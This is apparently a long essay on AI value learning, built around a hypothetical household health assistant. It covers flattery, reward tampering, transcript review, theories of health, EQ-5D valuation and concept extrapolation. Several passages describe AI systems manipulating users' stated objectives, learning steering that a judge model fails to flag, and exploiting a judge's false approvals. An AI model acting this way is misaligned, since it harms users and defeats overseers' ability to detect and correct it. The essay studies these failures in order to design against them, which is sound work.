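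Evidence on how flattery affects users is mixed. *SWAY* (2026) summarises research in which flattering models made people more confident in their current view without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. But even the deliberately flattering chatbots in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did not polarise people's choices. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) mentions an analysis by Moore and colleagues that found high rates of flattery in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. The researchers chose those logs because the users had been harmed, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how often flattery harms people.

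An increase in people's confidence would be enough to mislead a value learner, even if their choices stayed the same. Suppose the person tentatively says that check-ups matter most, and the assistant calls this a wise priority. The person's next answer will probably be firmer. If the assistant counts that answer as independent evidence, it will become more confident in an objective it has just endorsed.

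### Separating the questioner from the optimiser

The household assistant both asks about the objective and earns its score by pursuing it. A developer could divide these jobs between two programs, a questioner that finds out what the person wants and a planner that recommends walks and diets. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check whether such a division works, using a diagram of cause and effect. A system can gain by influencing something only if a chain of causes leads from its decisions, through that thing, to its reward.

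The questioner's reward should therefore not depend on how well the planner does. That rules out training the questioner on customer satisfaction. Training it to predict the person's later answers is also risky, since it could succeed by making those answers simpler. It would be safer to have it select questions by information gain under a fixed response model, and never to retrain the questioner on the results.

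The planner still talks to the person every day, so its recommendations can affect how the person feels about check-ups, and therefore what they tell the questioner next month. The developer can break this causal chain by scoring each recommendation against the objective on record when the planner made it. As Derek's case shows, that doesn't stop the planner from changing the person to serve an old objective, so the person needs a way to reopen the question. This makes the process somewhat riggable again, but a request from the person is at least harder for the planner to arrange than a question it can ask at will.

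A questioner that knows little about the person answering will also find it harder to steer the answers. Williams and colleagues note that models usually have no information about the paid annotators who rate them, so they can't tailor their behaviour to one annotator's weaknesses. But without such information, the questions will also suit the person less well.

### Fixing the questions in advance

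If the developer writes the questions before the assistant meets anyone, the assistant can't look for wordings that produce convenient answers. The developer should also decide in advance when the assistant asks, when it stops, how it interprets each answer and what it does if it gets no answer. The AI with the two guards never changes a question but gains by deciding when to stop investigating, and the robot whose parents both favour medicine gains by not asking at all.

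Fixed questions can still be bad, since even a neutrally worded question may create the preference it asks about. They also rule out follow-ups, which in Anthropic's interviews revealed the reasons behind people's first answers. A reasonable compromise is to fix a few core questions and let a language model follow up freely, but to change the planner's objective only after the person confirms the new one in answer to a fixed question. The follow-ups could still steer the person toward a particular answer, so somebody would have to read them.

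### Comparing answers with a baseline

Nobody can observe what one person would have said without the assistant, but a developer can estimate it for a group. Suppose 2,000 people sign up, and a random half have to wait six months for the assistant. An outside survey then asks everyone the same question about their objectives. If 35 per cent of those with the assistant name good readings as an objective, compared with 20 per cent of those who waited, the difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, which is far too large to be chance.

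The comparison would show that the assistant had changed what people say, but not whether the change was bad, since some people may have learned something true about blood pressure. Carroll and colleagues argue more broadly that a system that must not change how people would naturally develop also can't help them develop in a better direction. They note that influence is the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A large difference is therefore a reason to investigate, and the developer could start by asking people what changed their minds.

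Averages can also miss harm to a small group. If the assistant steers only the most suggestible 2 per cent and succeeds with half of them, the share who name good readings rises by 1 point, from 20 to 21 per cent. With 1,000 people in each half, that rise is well within the margin of error. The developer would need about 25,000 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### Independent review of transcripts

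Reading individual conversations can reveal manipulation that averages hide, but only if the sample includes it. If the assistant manipulates 2 per cent of users, a random sample of 50 users' transcripts has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them, compared with about 2 per cent for a sample of 200. Reviewers also have to recognise the manipulation. The language models that Williams and colleagues used as judges could identify open encouragement of harm but sometimes missed subtler steering. Reviewers need to see the system's actions as well as its messages, because talking someone out of a trip on account of the weather may look like ordinary advice unless the reviewer can see that the booking had just failed.

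The developer shouldn't feed the reviewers' verdicts straight back into training. In the booking task, filtering out conversations that a judge considered harmful taught the model a kind of steering that the judge didn't flag. If the developer instead responds to the verdicts by changing the incentive, for example by no longer using the thumbs-up as a reward, the system gains nothing by getting past the reviewers.

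Reviewers must also be able to stop a release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers said the model seemed slightly "off" before the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI launched it because users in trials had rated it well. Those ratings couldn't show what the testers had noticed, because they came from the people the model had learned to please.

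## Whether health and well-being can be built from observed components

When someone tells the household assistant "I want to be healthy", it could try to build a measure of health from its four readings (steps, weight, sleep and blood pressure), for instance by scoring each one and trying to raise the total.

There are three objections to this, and people often run them together:

- No fixed formula over the readings equals health.
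- Health is a latent variable, a quantity that people infer from observations and never measure directly.
- "Healthy" is partly a value judgement, so the facts about someone's body don't settle whether they are healthy.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A biologist may agree that doctors have to infer health but still insist that it is a plain fact about the body. A health economist may think that values decide what goes into a formula for health and still be willing to write one.

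The objection to formulas is the easiest to establish, at least for these readings. Two people of the same age can have identical steps, weight, sleep and blood pressure while one of them has an early cancer. Any formula that uses only those four numbers gives them the same score. Adding a scan would distinguish these two people, but not another pair who differ in something the scan doesn't detect. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) lists tuberculosis, diabetes, cirrhosis and breast cancer among the diseases that routine examinations find in people who feel fine.

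Scoring health by how close someone is to average doesn't work either. Red hair is unusual but healthy, while some diseases, perhaps including tooth decay, are nearly universal. Boorse also mentions a textbook that sets the upper limit of normal diastolic blood pressure at 95, and suggests that the limit may reflect higher rates of illness and death outside the normal range. If so, whoever set the limit needed information besides blood pressure to decide which readings were good.

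### Components and indicators

A measurable quantity related to health can be either a component, which helps make up or cause health, or an indicator, which reflects it. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives the example of melancholia, which people assess through indicators such as tiredness and disturbed sleep. Sleep should improve if the melancholia lifts, but a sleeping pill might improve sleep without affecting the melancholia.

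Pain is more plausibly a component of a cancer patient's quality of life. Relieving it makes the patient's life better, even if their fatigue stays the same. *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* describes the statistical difference. Indicators tend to rise and fall together, because one underlying thing drives them all, while components needn't move together. (Researchers call indicators "reflective" and components "formative" or "causal".)

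In practice, researchers disagree about which items are components and which are indicators. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* treats fatigue and pain as components in a model of cancer patients' quality of life, but notes that other models use the same two items as indicators. The intensive-care paper acknowledges that its own models, like many others in the field, treat components as if they were indicators. *The application of a network approach to Health-Related Quality of Life (HRQoL)* rejects both models and proposes a network in which items can affect each other directly. For example, pain can disturb sleep, and bad sleep can cause fatigue.

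The assistant's readings are just as mixed. Walking improves health, but healthy people also walk more, and shaking the phone raises the step count without benefiting anyone, so whether raising the count is worthwhile depends on how the assistant does it.

Even if health were only the sum of its components, the assistant would need to know how to weight them, and data on the components alone can't supply those weights. According to the intensive-care paper, a model with causal indicators also needs at least two variables that are outcomes of the concept. For these, the cancer model used patients' ratings of their overall health and quality of life, and an average of their scores for daily functioning. So even this approach relies on people's judgments of the whole as well as the parts.

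### A better reading without better health

Suppose that past data include a thorough medical assessment of many people, good enough to count as their true health, alongside a single reading. The reading equals health plus noise:

$$\text{reading} = \text{health} + \text{noise}.$$

Measure everything as a distance from the average, and let health have a variance of 1 and the noise an independent variance of 0.25. The best linear prediction of health is then

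$$\text{predicted health} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} \times \text{reading} = 0.8 \times \text{reading}.$$

This is a good predictor, which accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in health. The assistant uses it to compare two treatments. One raises health by 0.5, which raises the reading by the same amount, so the predicted gain is 0.4. The other raises only the reading, by 2, so the predicted gain is 1.6 even though health does not improve.

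More readings help less than one would hope. With four readings, each equal to health plus independent noise, the best formula multiplies each by about 0.235 and accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in health.

| Treatment | True gain in health | Predicted from one reading | Predicted from four readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises health by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Raises one reading by 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.47 |

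The treatments now score the same, and one that raised a single reading by 3 would score higher. The formula fits the past data, in which people's readings were high mostly because they were healthy, but the useless treatment raises readings without improving health.

Vitamin E is a real case of this. Lalumera (2025), in *Health Concepts in Medicine*, reports that it reduces the clumping of blood platelets, which seems good for the heart, but has a neutral or even harmful effect on deaths from cardiovascular disease. Not every reading behaves this way. High blood pressure damages arteries, so lowering it usually does some good, though we assume that the household assistant's tablet is an exception.

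The assistant might ask the person how much each reading matters to them. If there is only one reading and they give it a weight of $w$, the real treatment scores $0.5w$ and the useless one scores $2w$. The useless treatment scores four times as high for any positive weight, and both score zero if the weight is zero. With four readings, the person can avoid this mistake by giving less weight to the reading that the useless treatment affects, but a different useless treatment can then score well by raising one of the other three.

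The weights apply to the readings, while the treatments differ in how they change the readings. The person may know this, and might say that they care about blood pressure only because it indicates something about their heart. That remark is more useful to the assistant than any set of weights, but to use it, the assistant needs a causal model that includes health as a separate variable.

### The pointers problem

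John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a more general form of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People value things they infer, such as trees, friends and a friend's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They also want a friend to be happy, not just to look happy. But "friend" and "happy" are variables in a person's model of the world, and an AI system has a different model. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in the system's model, correspond to the variables in the person's model, if any do.

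In symbols, let $U_H$ be the value a person puts on states described in their own terms, and let $\phi$ translate a state $s$ from the system's terms into theirs. The translation may be uncertain, so the system should value $s$ at

$$U_{AI}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_H(\phi(s))\right].$$

This is easy to write down, but somebody has to supply $\phi$.

Sometimes people value things that have no counterpart in an assistant's model of the world, as in Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. *Understanding the Concept of Health* (Nordenfelt, 2007) recounts that medieval followers of the Roman physician Galen thought a healthy body kept four humours in balance: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. An assistant that relies on modern physiology can't balance the humours of a patient who asks for this. But Galen also described health as a state in which we have no pain and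 nothing keeps us from our daily activities, which has a modern counterpart. Most people would probably want the assistant to aim for that state, but the patient never said they wanted it and may have thought the balance mattered for some other reason.

Behaviour can't settle the translation. Suppose someone's choices maximise the expected value of $u(x)$, where $x$ is their health. Now define a second goal that depends only on what they observe, $o$, and what they do, $a$:

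$$u'(o, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(x) \mid o, a\right],$$

where the average uses the person's own beliefs. A person with either goal makes the same choices in every situation, so an observer can't tell someone who cares about their health from someone who cares about their best estimate of it. The two goals start to give different advice when the system knows something that the person doesn't, such as that the tablet won't lengthen their life.

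People also value things that never affect their choices, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx concludes that a system has to predict most of what people care about from a limited sample.

### Why asking meets the same obstacle

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. Unless the AI already considers genocide important, the pictures probably won't show it, and people will rank that world as high as a peaceful one. If a few pictures do show mass graves on the news, people will rank those worlds low, and the AI may learn that they prefer genocides to stay off the news.

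The household assistant could make the same mistake on a small scale. It describes two possible summers by their meals, walks and readings, and asks which is better. A tumour is growing in one of them, but the description omits it because the assistant hasn't learned that tumours matter more than step counts.

The AI system could instead ask the person to rank its actions. Wentworth argues that this fails because people can't work through all the effects of an action, their beliefs about the effects may be wrong, and the action may not fit into their picture of the world at all. For example, a premodern thinker had no way to consider genetic engineering, and many people today would struggle to say whether they want a particular change in their gut bacteria.

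The assistant can ask in its own terms, which the person may not understand, or in the person's terms, which it then has to translate. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing human languages aren't good enough for communicating with models about the concepts the models have learned, and proposes new words. New words could make some questions possible. But somebody has to teach the person what a new word refers to before they can say whether they want more of it, and the teacher's choice of examples will affect their answer.

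Wentworth doesn't think all of this is hopeless. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the planet, and even an alien would find it useful for making predictions. Some aspects of health seem to be patterns of this kind. Any good model of the human body will distinguish a broken leg from an unbroken one, but it is much less clear that the model will contain a variable for being well enough to enjoy one's grandchildren.

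### Boorse's factual account

Boorse would say that health is the kind of thing a good model of the body contains. In his account, a normal function of a body part is what that part typically contributes to survival and reproduction in a reference class, which is an age group of one sex. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level. These definitions use only statistics and biology, so on his view they involve no value judgement.

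This explains some judgments that are hard to explain on rival accounts. An adult who can't walk has something wrong with them, but a baby who can't walk doesn't. Being short can make someone's life worse than a minor allergy would, yet doctors count only the allergy as a disease. A man whose short sight keeps him out of the infantry is lucky, but there is still something wrong with his eyes. If "disease" just meant "bad for you", it would be hard to see why doctors talk this way.

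Values may still enter through the choices that the definition requires. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse can't defend his claim that empirical facts alone determine health. One difficulty is choosing the reference class. An eighty-year-old woman's blood pressure may be typical for her age but high compared with that of thirty-year-old women. Even a full biological description of both groups doesn't determine which comparison to make. Boorse concedes that an organism's highest goals are partly indeterminate and depend on a biologist's interests. He picks survival and reproduction because he finds them in physiology textbooks.

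The dispute continues. Hausman (2014) proposes amending Boorse's theory so that it compares how efficiently parts function, without relying on statistics. Boorse (2024) defends his theory against Jerome Wakefield, who thinks that a disorder must also harm the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts of Disease and Health*, recent philosophers have tended to see concepts of disease as combining facts about the body with judgements about behaviour or well-being.

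Even if Boorse is right, the assistant shouldn't maximise health in his sense just because someone says "I want to be healthy". Read literally, his definition implies that a contraceptive pill makes a woman less healthy, because it reduces a function that contributes to reproduction. Boorse would not conclude that she should stop taking it. He insists that calling a condition a disease doesn't imply that anyone should treat it, and that a condition isn't a disease just because someone should treat it. His account describes bodies and leaves open how much a person should care about each departure from normal.

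### Health as the ability to pursue one's goals

Nordenfelt defines health for the whole person: people are completely healthy if their body and mind give them, in standard circumstances, the second-order ability to realise all their vital goals. Vital goals are the states of affairs that are necessary, and together sufficient, for a person's minimal happiness in the long run. A second-order ability is the ability to acquire an ability. Venkatapuram (2012), in *Health, Vital Goals, and Central Human Capabilities*, repeats Nordenfelt's example of an African farmer who moves to a Nordic country and can't make a living there at first, but isn't ill because she can learn to.

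Another argument against using a formula to calculate health from medical readings comes from an example in Lalumera, who contrasts a ski instructor living in an Alpine hut with a retired translator who has a car at the door. The same stiff knee might keep the instructor from a vital goal and hardly affect the translator. If so, two people could match on every medical test and still differ in health.

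If Nordenfelt is right, value learning faces a circular problem. The assistant wanted to know what "healthy" meant so that it could work out what the person wanted, but it has to know what the person wants, or at least what they need for a minimally happy life, before it can work out what "healthy" means. The person's answer still has some use, since it tells the assistant to protect their ability to do certain things, but it doesn't specify which things.

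Venkatapuram admires the theory but objects that Nordenfelt never lists any vital goals. He also worries that, under the phrase "standard circumstances", a woman might count as healthy by local standards while she is in serious danger because local custom denies women decent care in pregnancy. He would replace each person's own goals with a set of central capabilities that every person needs for a life of equal dignity. That would protect people who have learned to expect very little, but it would also give a household assistant grounds to overrule someone who sincerely doesn't care about one of the capabilities.

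The World Health Organization defines health even more broadly, as complete physical, mental and social well-being. Critics say this definition would make anyone without a successful life unhealthy. Lalumera sorts medical definitions into four families (absence of disease, well-being, ability, and adaptation or resilience) and finds no consensus among them.

Lalumera cites the philosopher Alex Broadbent's point that a judgement can be evaluative and objective at once, as in "torture is objectively bad". So even if judgements about health are evaluative, it doesn't follow that health is whatever anyone says it is. The assistant also doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on what health is. It needs to know which concept this person was using, and it couldn't learn that from a proof that Boorse had the best theory of disease.

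### Simple and plural accounts of well-being

The person might have said "I want to live well" instead. Hedonism, the view that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, would make this much simpler, because there would be one quantity to pursue and any tiredness a treatment caused would count against the treatment. But the assistant still couldn't observe pleasure directly. It would have to infer it from smiles and self-reports, both of which can improve when pleasure doesn't.

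Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions, also poses a challenge to hedonism. Many people say they would refuse to enter, which suggests that they want more than pleasure. A hedonist can reply that these people distrust the machine or just dislike drastic change. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) reports that some researchers see the same contrast between AI systems that seek rewarding inputs, which would enter the machine, and those that value states of the real world, which generally wouldn't.

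Index accounts list several goods and combine them into a score. The United Nations' Human Development Index scores countries on life expectancy, education and income. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, which multiply time by a quality weight, where 1 is perfect health. Anyone can inspect such an index and argue about its weights, which is an advantage over a hidden judgement. An index may also be good enough for a health service even if nobody thinks it captures what makes a life go well.

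An index of quality-adjusted life years can be unreliable for one person's decision, because a small change in the quality estimate can reverse the result. Suppose someone expects 20 more years at a quality of 0.9, or 18 quality-adjusted years. A strict diet would add two years but leave them hungry and irritable. If that lowered their quality of life to 0.85, the diet would raise the total to 18.7. If it lowered it to 0.8, the total would fall to 17.6. Few people could say which of the two figures was right.

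The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova doubts that one theory of well-being can serve every purpose. Lalumera borrows her scheme, in which a general concept such as well-being justifies several narrower constructs, each with its own measures. For people with diabetes, the construct might cover fatigue, taking part in daily activities and changes in family roles. A study of young children would need a different construct. On this view, the assistant should look for a construct that suits this person and the decisions it will help with, rather than for the correct formula for well-being.

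Value pluralists go further and doubt that a single number can rank all of a person's options. Suppose the person can't say whether they prefer the strict diet or their present life. If the two were exactly equal in value, one extra month of life from the diet should make them prefer it, but often they remain undecided. They may be unsure of two values that do exist, or they may have no rate at which they would trade comfort for years of life. The usual response model can't represent the second case, because it assigns every option a number and treats indecision as a near-tie.

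*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests representing such options by vectors or ranges of values, which can leave some pairs unranked. For an unranked pair, the assistant could describe both options and leave the choice open, which is more honest than reporting that one wins by 0.02. The paper also proposes that systems learn evaluative concepts such as "healthy", because people construct many of their preferences from those concepts.

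### Whether language models already understand the word

A natural reply is that language models have made this worry outdated. If someone describes the household assistant's tablet to a current model and asks whether the tablet makes a person healthier, the model will normally answer no and explain why. It can also distinguish components from indicators, summarise Boorse and Nordenfelt, and follow up with questions about the person's grandchildren, all without anyone having to write a formula.

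This is a strong reply to the example with the two treatments. The regression failed because it used only the correlation between readings and health. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what causes what, including reports of trials in which a reading improved and patients didn't. Training on human writing also makes the pointers problem look more tractable, since the resulting model probably has some internal representation that corresponds to "healthy".

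But even if a system has a concept of health, developers still have to make it optimise that concept rather than a similar one. They might look inside the model for whatever represents health and reward the system for increasing it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that split a model's internal activity into separate features. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and artificially changing one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised conditions. The paper concludes that a feature's correlation with a concept doesn't establish that changing the feature will change only that concept. The study wasn't about health or long-term optimisation, so it is only indirect evidence. But it shows that a feature inside a model, like the reading, can help predict something without being a reliable way to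 change it.

The developer could instead have the model judge plans in words. Suppose the model recognises every excellent plan and wrongly calls 1 per cent of the others excellent. People would find it very reliable in conversation. But if a planner searches 10,000 plans, of which 10 are excellent, the model will approve those 10 and about 100 others. A planner that picks an approved plan at random will get one that was wrongly approved about ten times in eleven. A planner that learns from the model's verdicts could do worse, because it would learn to produce the sort of plan that the model wrongly approves.

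The calculation assumes that excellent plans are rare and that the planner searches widely. If the assistant only has to choose between a walk, a tablet and a diet, a judge that is right 99 per cent of the time is excellent. The developer can also use the model to veto plans, or to compare a few that doctors wrote, without searching for the highest-scoring plan. The case for relying on a language model's grasp of "healthy" is therefore much stronger for modest advice than for optimising far beyond anything that people have demonstrated.

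There is a further risk if the system keeps refining the concepts that define its goals while it pursues those goals. No system can track the world in full detail, so it must decide which differences matter. Petersen points out that little separates learning abstractions that help a system achieve its goals from learning ones that make the goals look achieved. An assistant might come to treat "stable" as good enough for "healthy", first because the distinction rarely matters and later because doing so raises its score.

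Fluency also makes the disagreement between definitions harder to notice. A good language model uses something like Boorse's concept of health when a pathologist talks about a healthy liver, and something more like Nordenfelt's when a retired dancer talks about staying healthy. A competent speaker should switch like this, but an objective has to keep to one sense, because the assistant must decide whether the tablet counts as an improvement. If the sense depends on the conversation, a small change in wording could change the recommendation. The person's statement that they want to be healthy doesn't settle which sense they meant, so the assistant still has to find out, even if its model can use all of them.

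## What can be learned about health and well-being by asking

Health services face a version of the household assistant's problem when they must choose between a drug that relieves pain and an operation that helps people walk. They have no agreed definition of health either. Since the 1970s, health economists have avoided the need for one by describing states of health in a few words and asking people how bad each would be.

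### EQ-5D and the time trade-off

Researchers in the EuroQol Group introduced the EQ-5D questionnaire in 1990. It describes someone's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each dimension, which gives $3^5 = 243$ possible states. A later version has five levels and 3,125 states.

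These descriptions still need values. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living in a given state for ten years and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person can't choose between the two. Suppose this happens at seven years. If a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, the value $v$ of a year in the state is

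$$10v = 7 \times 1, \qquad v = 0.7.$$

This treats every year as equally important, but many people care less about distant years. If someone values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, the three years they gave up were the ones they valued least, so the same answer implies a value of about 0.75.

Nobody could value all 243 states in one interview. *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (Dolan, 1997) reports the British values, for which nearly 3,000 adults each valued a sample from a set of 42 states and a regression estimated the rest. Moderate pain with some problems in usual activities has a value of 0.76. The worst state has a value of −0.59, which means that on average people judged it worse than being dead.

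EQ-5D has no dimension for tiredness. If the household assistant's tablet leaves someone tired but still able to do everything they normally do, they score 1, the same as in full health. If the tiredness causes some problems with their usual activities, they score 0.88. Because of such gaps, researchers have tested extra questions on tiredness, sleep and eyesight. The pointers problem arises in an ordinary survey like this because people can only value what the description mentions.

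### Patients, the public and adaptation

People who have a health condition often rate life with it more highly than people who only imagine having it. *Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) cites a comparison in which the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. At these values, the public would give up about six of ten years of life to avoid dialysis, while patients would give up a little over four.

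The gap in the dialysis figures is striking, but probably larger than most. A meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients' time trade-off values were about 0.05 higher on average, while an earlier one by Dolders and colleagues (2006) found no significant difference.

One explanation is that healthy people imagine the loss but forget that they would get used to it. The best-known evidence for adaptation is weaker than its reputation suggests. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 and the comparison group at 3.82. The paralysed group was happier than many people would expect but still less happy than the comparison group, and a single interview can't show whether anyone had adapted.

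Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, are better suited to this. Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 British people for a shorter time. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) applied a different statistical model to the same British survey and estimated that people recovered 30 to 50 per cent of the loss. The estimated amount of adaptation therefore depends on the analysis as well as on the disability, but neither study supports the popular idea that people return to their earlier level of satisfaction.

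Even if people adapt only partially, it matters when the assistant asks them. If the higher estimate is right and the tablet lowers someone's satisfaction by 1 point at first, an assistant that waits a few years to ask may record a loss of only 0.5 points.

Patients know what their condition is like, which is a strong reason to listen to them, but the answer people give after living with a condition isn't obviously better than the one they gave before. In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) found that former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, valued life with a colostomy about as low as the general public did and lower than current patients did. The former patients had lived with a colostomy too, so either they had forgotten what it was like or current patients were making the best of it, and the valuations alone can't show which.

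Health services often use the public's values because the public pays. The assistant serves one person, so it doesn't have that reason to prefer a stranger's guess. It could ask the person before they try the tablet, after a month, and again if they stop, and keep all three answers.

### What the previous question does

Answers to broad questions about well-being also depend on what comes just before the questions. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when the question about marriage came first, presumably because people still had their marriage in mind. The correlation fell to 0.18 in a third group, which heard an introduction presenting the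 two questions as a pair. These people seem to have taken the second question, about life as a whole, to mean life apart from their marriage.

A later meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi (2005) found that such effects were usually much smaller. But *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton, 2012) describes a large one in a Gallup survey that economists rely on. Gallup asked a random half of respondents about politics before asking them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and that half placed themselves roughly 0.6 of a step lower than the rest. Similarly, if an assistant asks about someone's life right after discussing their blood pressure, the answer could easily mostly reflect their blood pressure.

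Order effects and other signs that people construct preferences when asked are a good reason not to let one broad answer define a person's health. The answers can still be useful evidence.

### Fitting the concept to cases

The British values for EQ-5D were produced in a somewhat similar way. Members of the public judged particular health states rather than giving a theory of health, and a regression produced weights that came close to their judgements. The assistant could do the same for one person by describing hypothetical weeks and asking which they would call healthy.

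Which weeks the assistant asks about matters more than how many. Let $r$ be how good the readings are and $e$ how energetic the person feels, and suppose the person's judgement depends on $w_r r + w_e e$. If $r = e$ in every example, this equals $(w_r + w_e)\,r$, so any weights with the same total fit equally well, even after a thousand weeks. To tell the two weights apart, the assistant has to describe a week with good readings and no energy.

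Language models don't reliably identify what someone values from choices that have more than one explanation. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of someone who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that this person wants explanations or that they want family doctors. The researchers built 400 such pairings of a value with a superficial feature, showed models a user's choices, then separated the two and asked what the user would choose next. The nine models followed the value in 30 per cent of cases on average, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling them to follow the value helped only slightly, and asking them to reason step by step made them follow it less often.

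Forty examples worked no better than five, which makes sense because every example supported both readings. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, since some people do prefer family doctors. The models they tested are no longer the best available, and newer ones may predict the value more often. That would improve guesses about people in general, but it wouldn't establish what this person meant.

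### One clear answer as an anchor

Another approach is to ask for explicit feedback occasionally and use it to interpret everything else. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this on Twitter. People click on posts for many reasons, including anger and temptation, so clicks are a poor measure of whether someone values a post. The researchers treat value as a latent variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values the post and 0 if not, and estimate

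$$P(V = 1 \mid \text{behaviour}).$$

To connect $V$ to behaviour, they need an anchor, one kind of feedback whose meaning they assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people who press it don't value the post.

A simple example shows how a rarely used button can calibrate other signals, such as sharing and clicking. Suppose that users don't value half of all posts, that they press the button on 1 per cent of posts, and that they never press it on posts they value but are equally likely to press it on any post they don't. They then press it on 2 per cent of the posts they don't value. If they press it on 0.2 per cent of the posts they have shared, then a tenth of the shared posts are unvalued, because $0.002 / 0.02 = 0.1$. If they press it on 0.6 per cent of the posts they have clicked on, then three tenths of those are unvalued. Sharing is therefore better evidence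 of value than clicking in this example. Changing the initial guess of one half would change these figures but not their order.

The real model allows behaviours to depend on one another. It requires that the anchor carries information about value whatever else the user did, that no other behaviour in the model results from it, and that a press means the same thing regardless of the behaviours that led to it. With data from millions of users, the model ranked retweets above replies and replies above clicks as evidence of value. That ordering is plausible but doesn't prove that the model measures value. Milli and colleagues evaluate the model qualitatively rather than by engagement, because they distrusted engagement as a measure.

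The household assistant could offer a button labelled "this is making me feel worse" and learn which patterns of sleep and steps tend to come before a press. The choice of anchor determines what the latent variable means, so the assistant would learn about feeling well from the button but about something closer to disease from a doctor's warning.

The simple calculation also goes wrong if good readings make people less willing to complain. Suppose exhausted people press the button half as often when their readings are normal, because they assume they must be fine. The assistant would then estimate half the true rate of exhaustion among people with normal readings, the group in which it most needs to notice exhaustion. The full method can represent this, but it needs outside information about how readings relate to feeling unwell. For Twitter, the researchers estimated the corresponding figures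 by comparing randomly chosen posts with posts picked by the recommendation algorithm. They call this a heuristic, since an algorithm trained to get clicks will raise clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

### Criteria written by experts

Experts can give far more detail about health than most people could give about their own. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging a model's replies in 5,000 conversations about health. Most of the 48,562 distinct criteria are specific to one conversation, and each is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points the reply earned divided by the total positive points. OpenAI's o3 did best at the time, with 60 per cent.

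Suppose a physician writes three criteria for a conversation about the tablet: 8 points for explaining what it does to blood pressure, 6 for mentioning tiredness and 6 for asking how much tiredness would matter to the person. A reply that explains both effects and asks nothing scores $14/20$, or 70 per cent. The physician has included the right question, but a model can do well without asking it. If the model does ask, the criteria can't contain the answer, because it differs between people.

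HealthBench rewards models for seeking missing context and was never meant to define health. Its criteria are good at catching errors that would matter for nearly everyone, such as a missed emergency or a wrong dose. They don't measure what happens to the patient afterwards, and a physician sets the points for each criterion before knowing who is asking. When OpenAI used criteria from the public to predict which replies people preferred, the criteria did so much better for groups than for individuals. The assistant could therefore use expert criteria to rule out dangerous advice and leave the remaining choice to the person.

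### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong's work on concepts starts with how they can fail when the world changes. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That definition worked because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. A police AI that used it today would arrest heart surgeons. They call this breakdown *model splintering*. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

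There may be several ways to extend a concept to new cases. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong observes that the old idea of temperature has led to at least two newer ones, one in physics and one in the study of how warm people feel. He proposes that a system should find several extensions that agree on past cases but differ on new ones, then ask people which they mean.

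Suppose that in all the household assistant's past data, the person called themselves healthy when their readings were normal and they had energy, and unhealthy when neither was true. Now a treatment normalises every reading and leaves them exhausted. Four simple rules fit the past equally well:

| "Healthy" means | Normal readings, exhausted | Poor readings, full of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal readings | healthy | not healthy |
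| Having energy | not healthy | healthy |
| Both | not healthy | not healthy |
| Either | healthy | healthy |

The assistant can ask, "Your readings are all normal and you're exhausted. Would you call yourself healthy?" A "no" eliminates the first and last rules. To find out whether energy alone is enough, it also has to ask about a case where the readings are abnormal and the person has plenty of energy.

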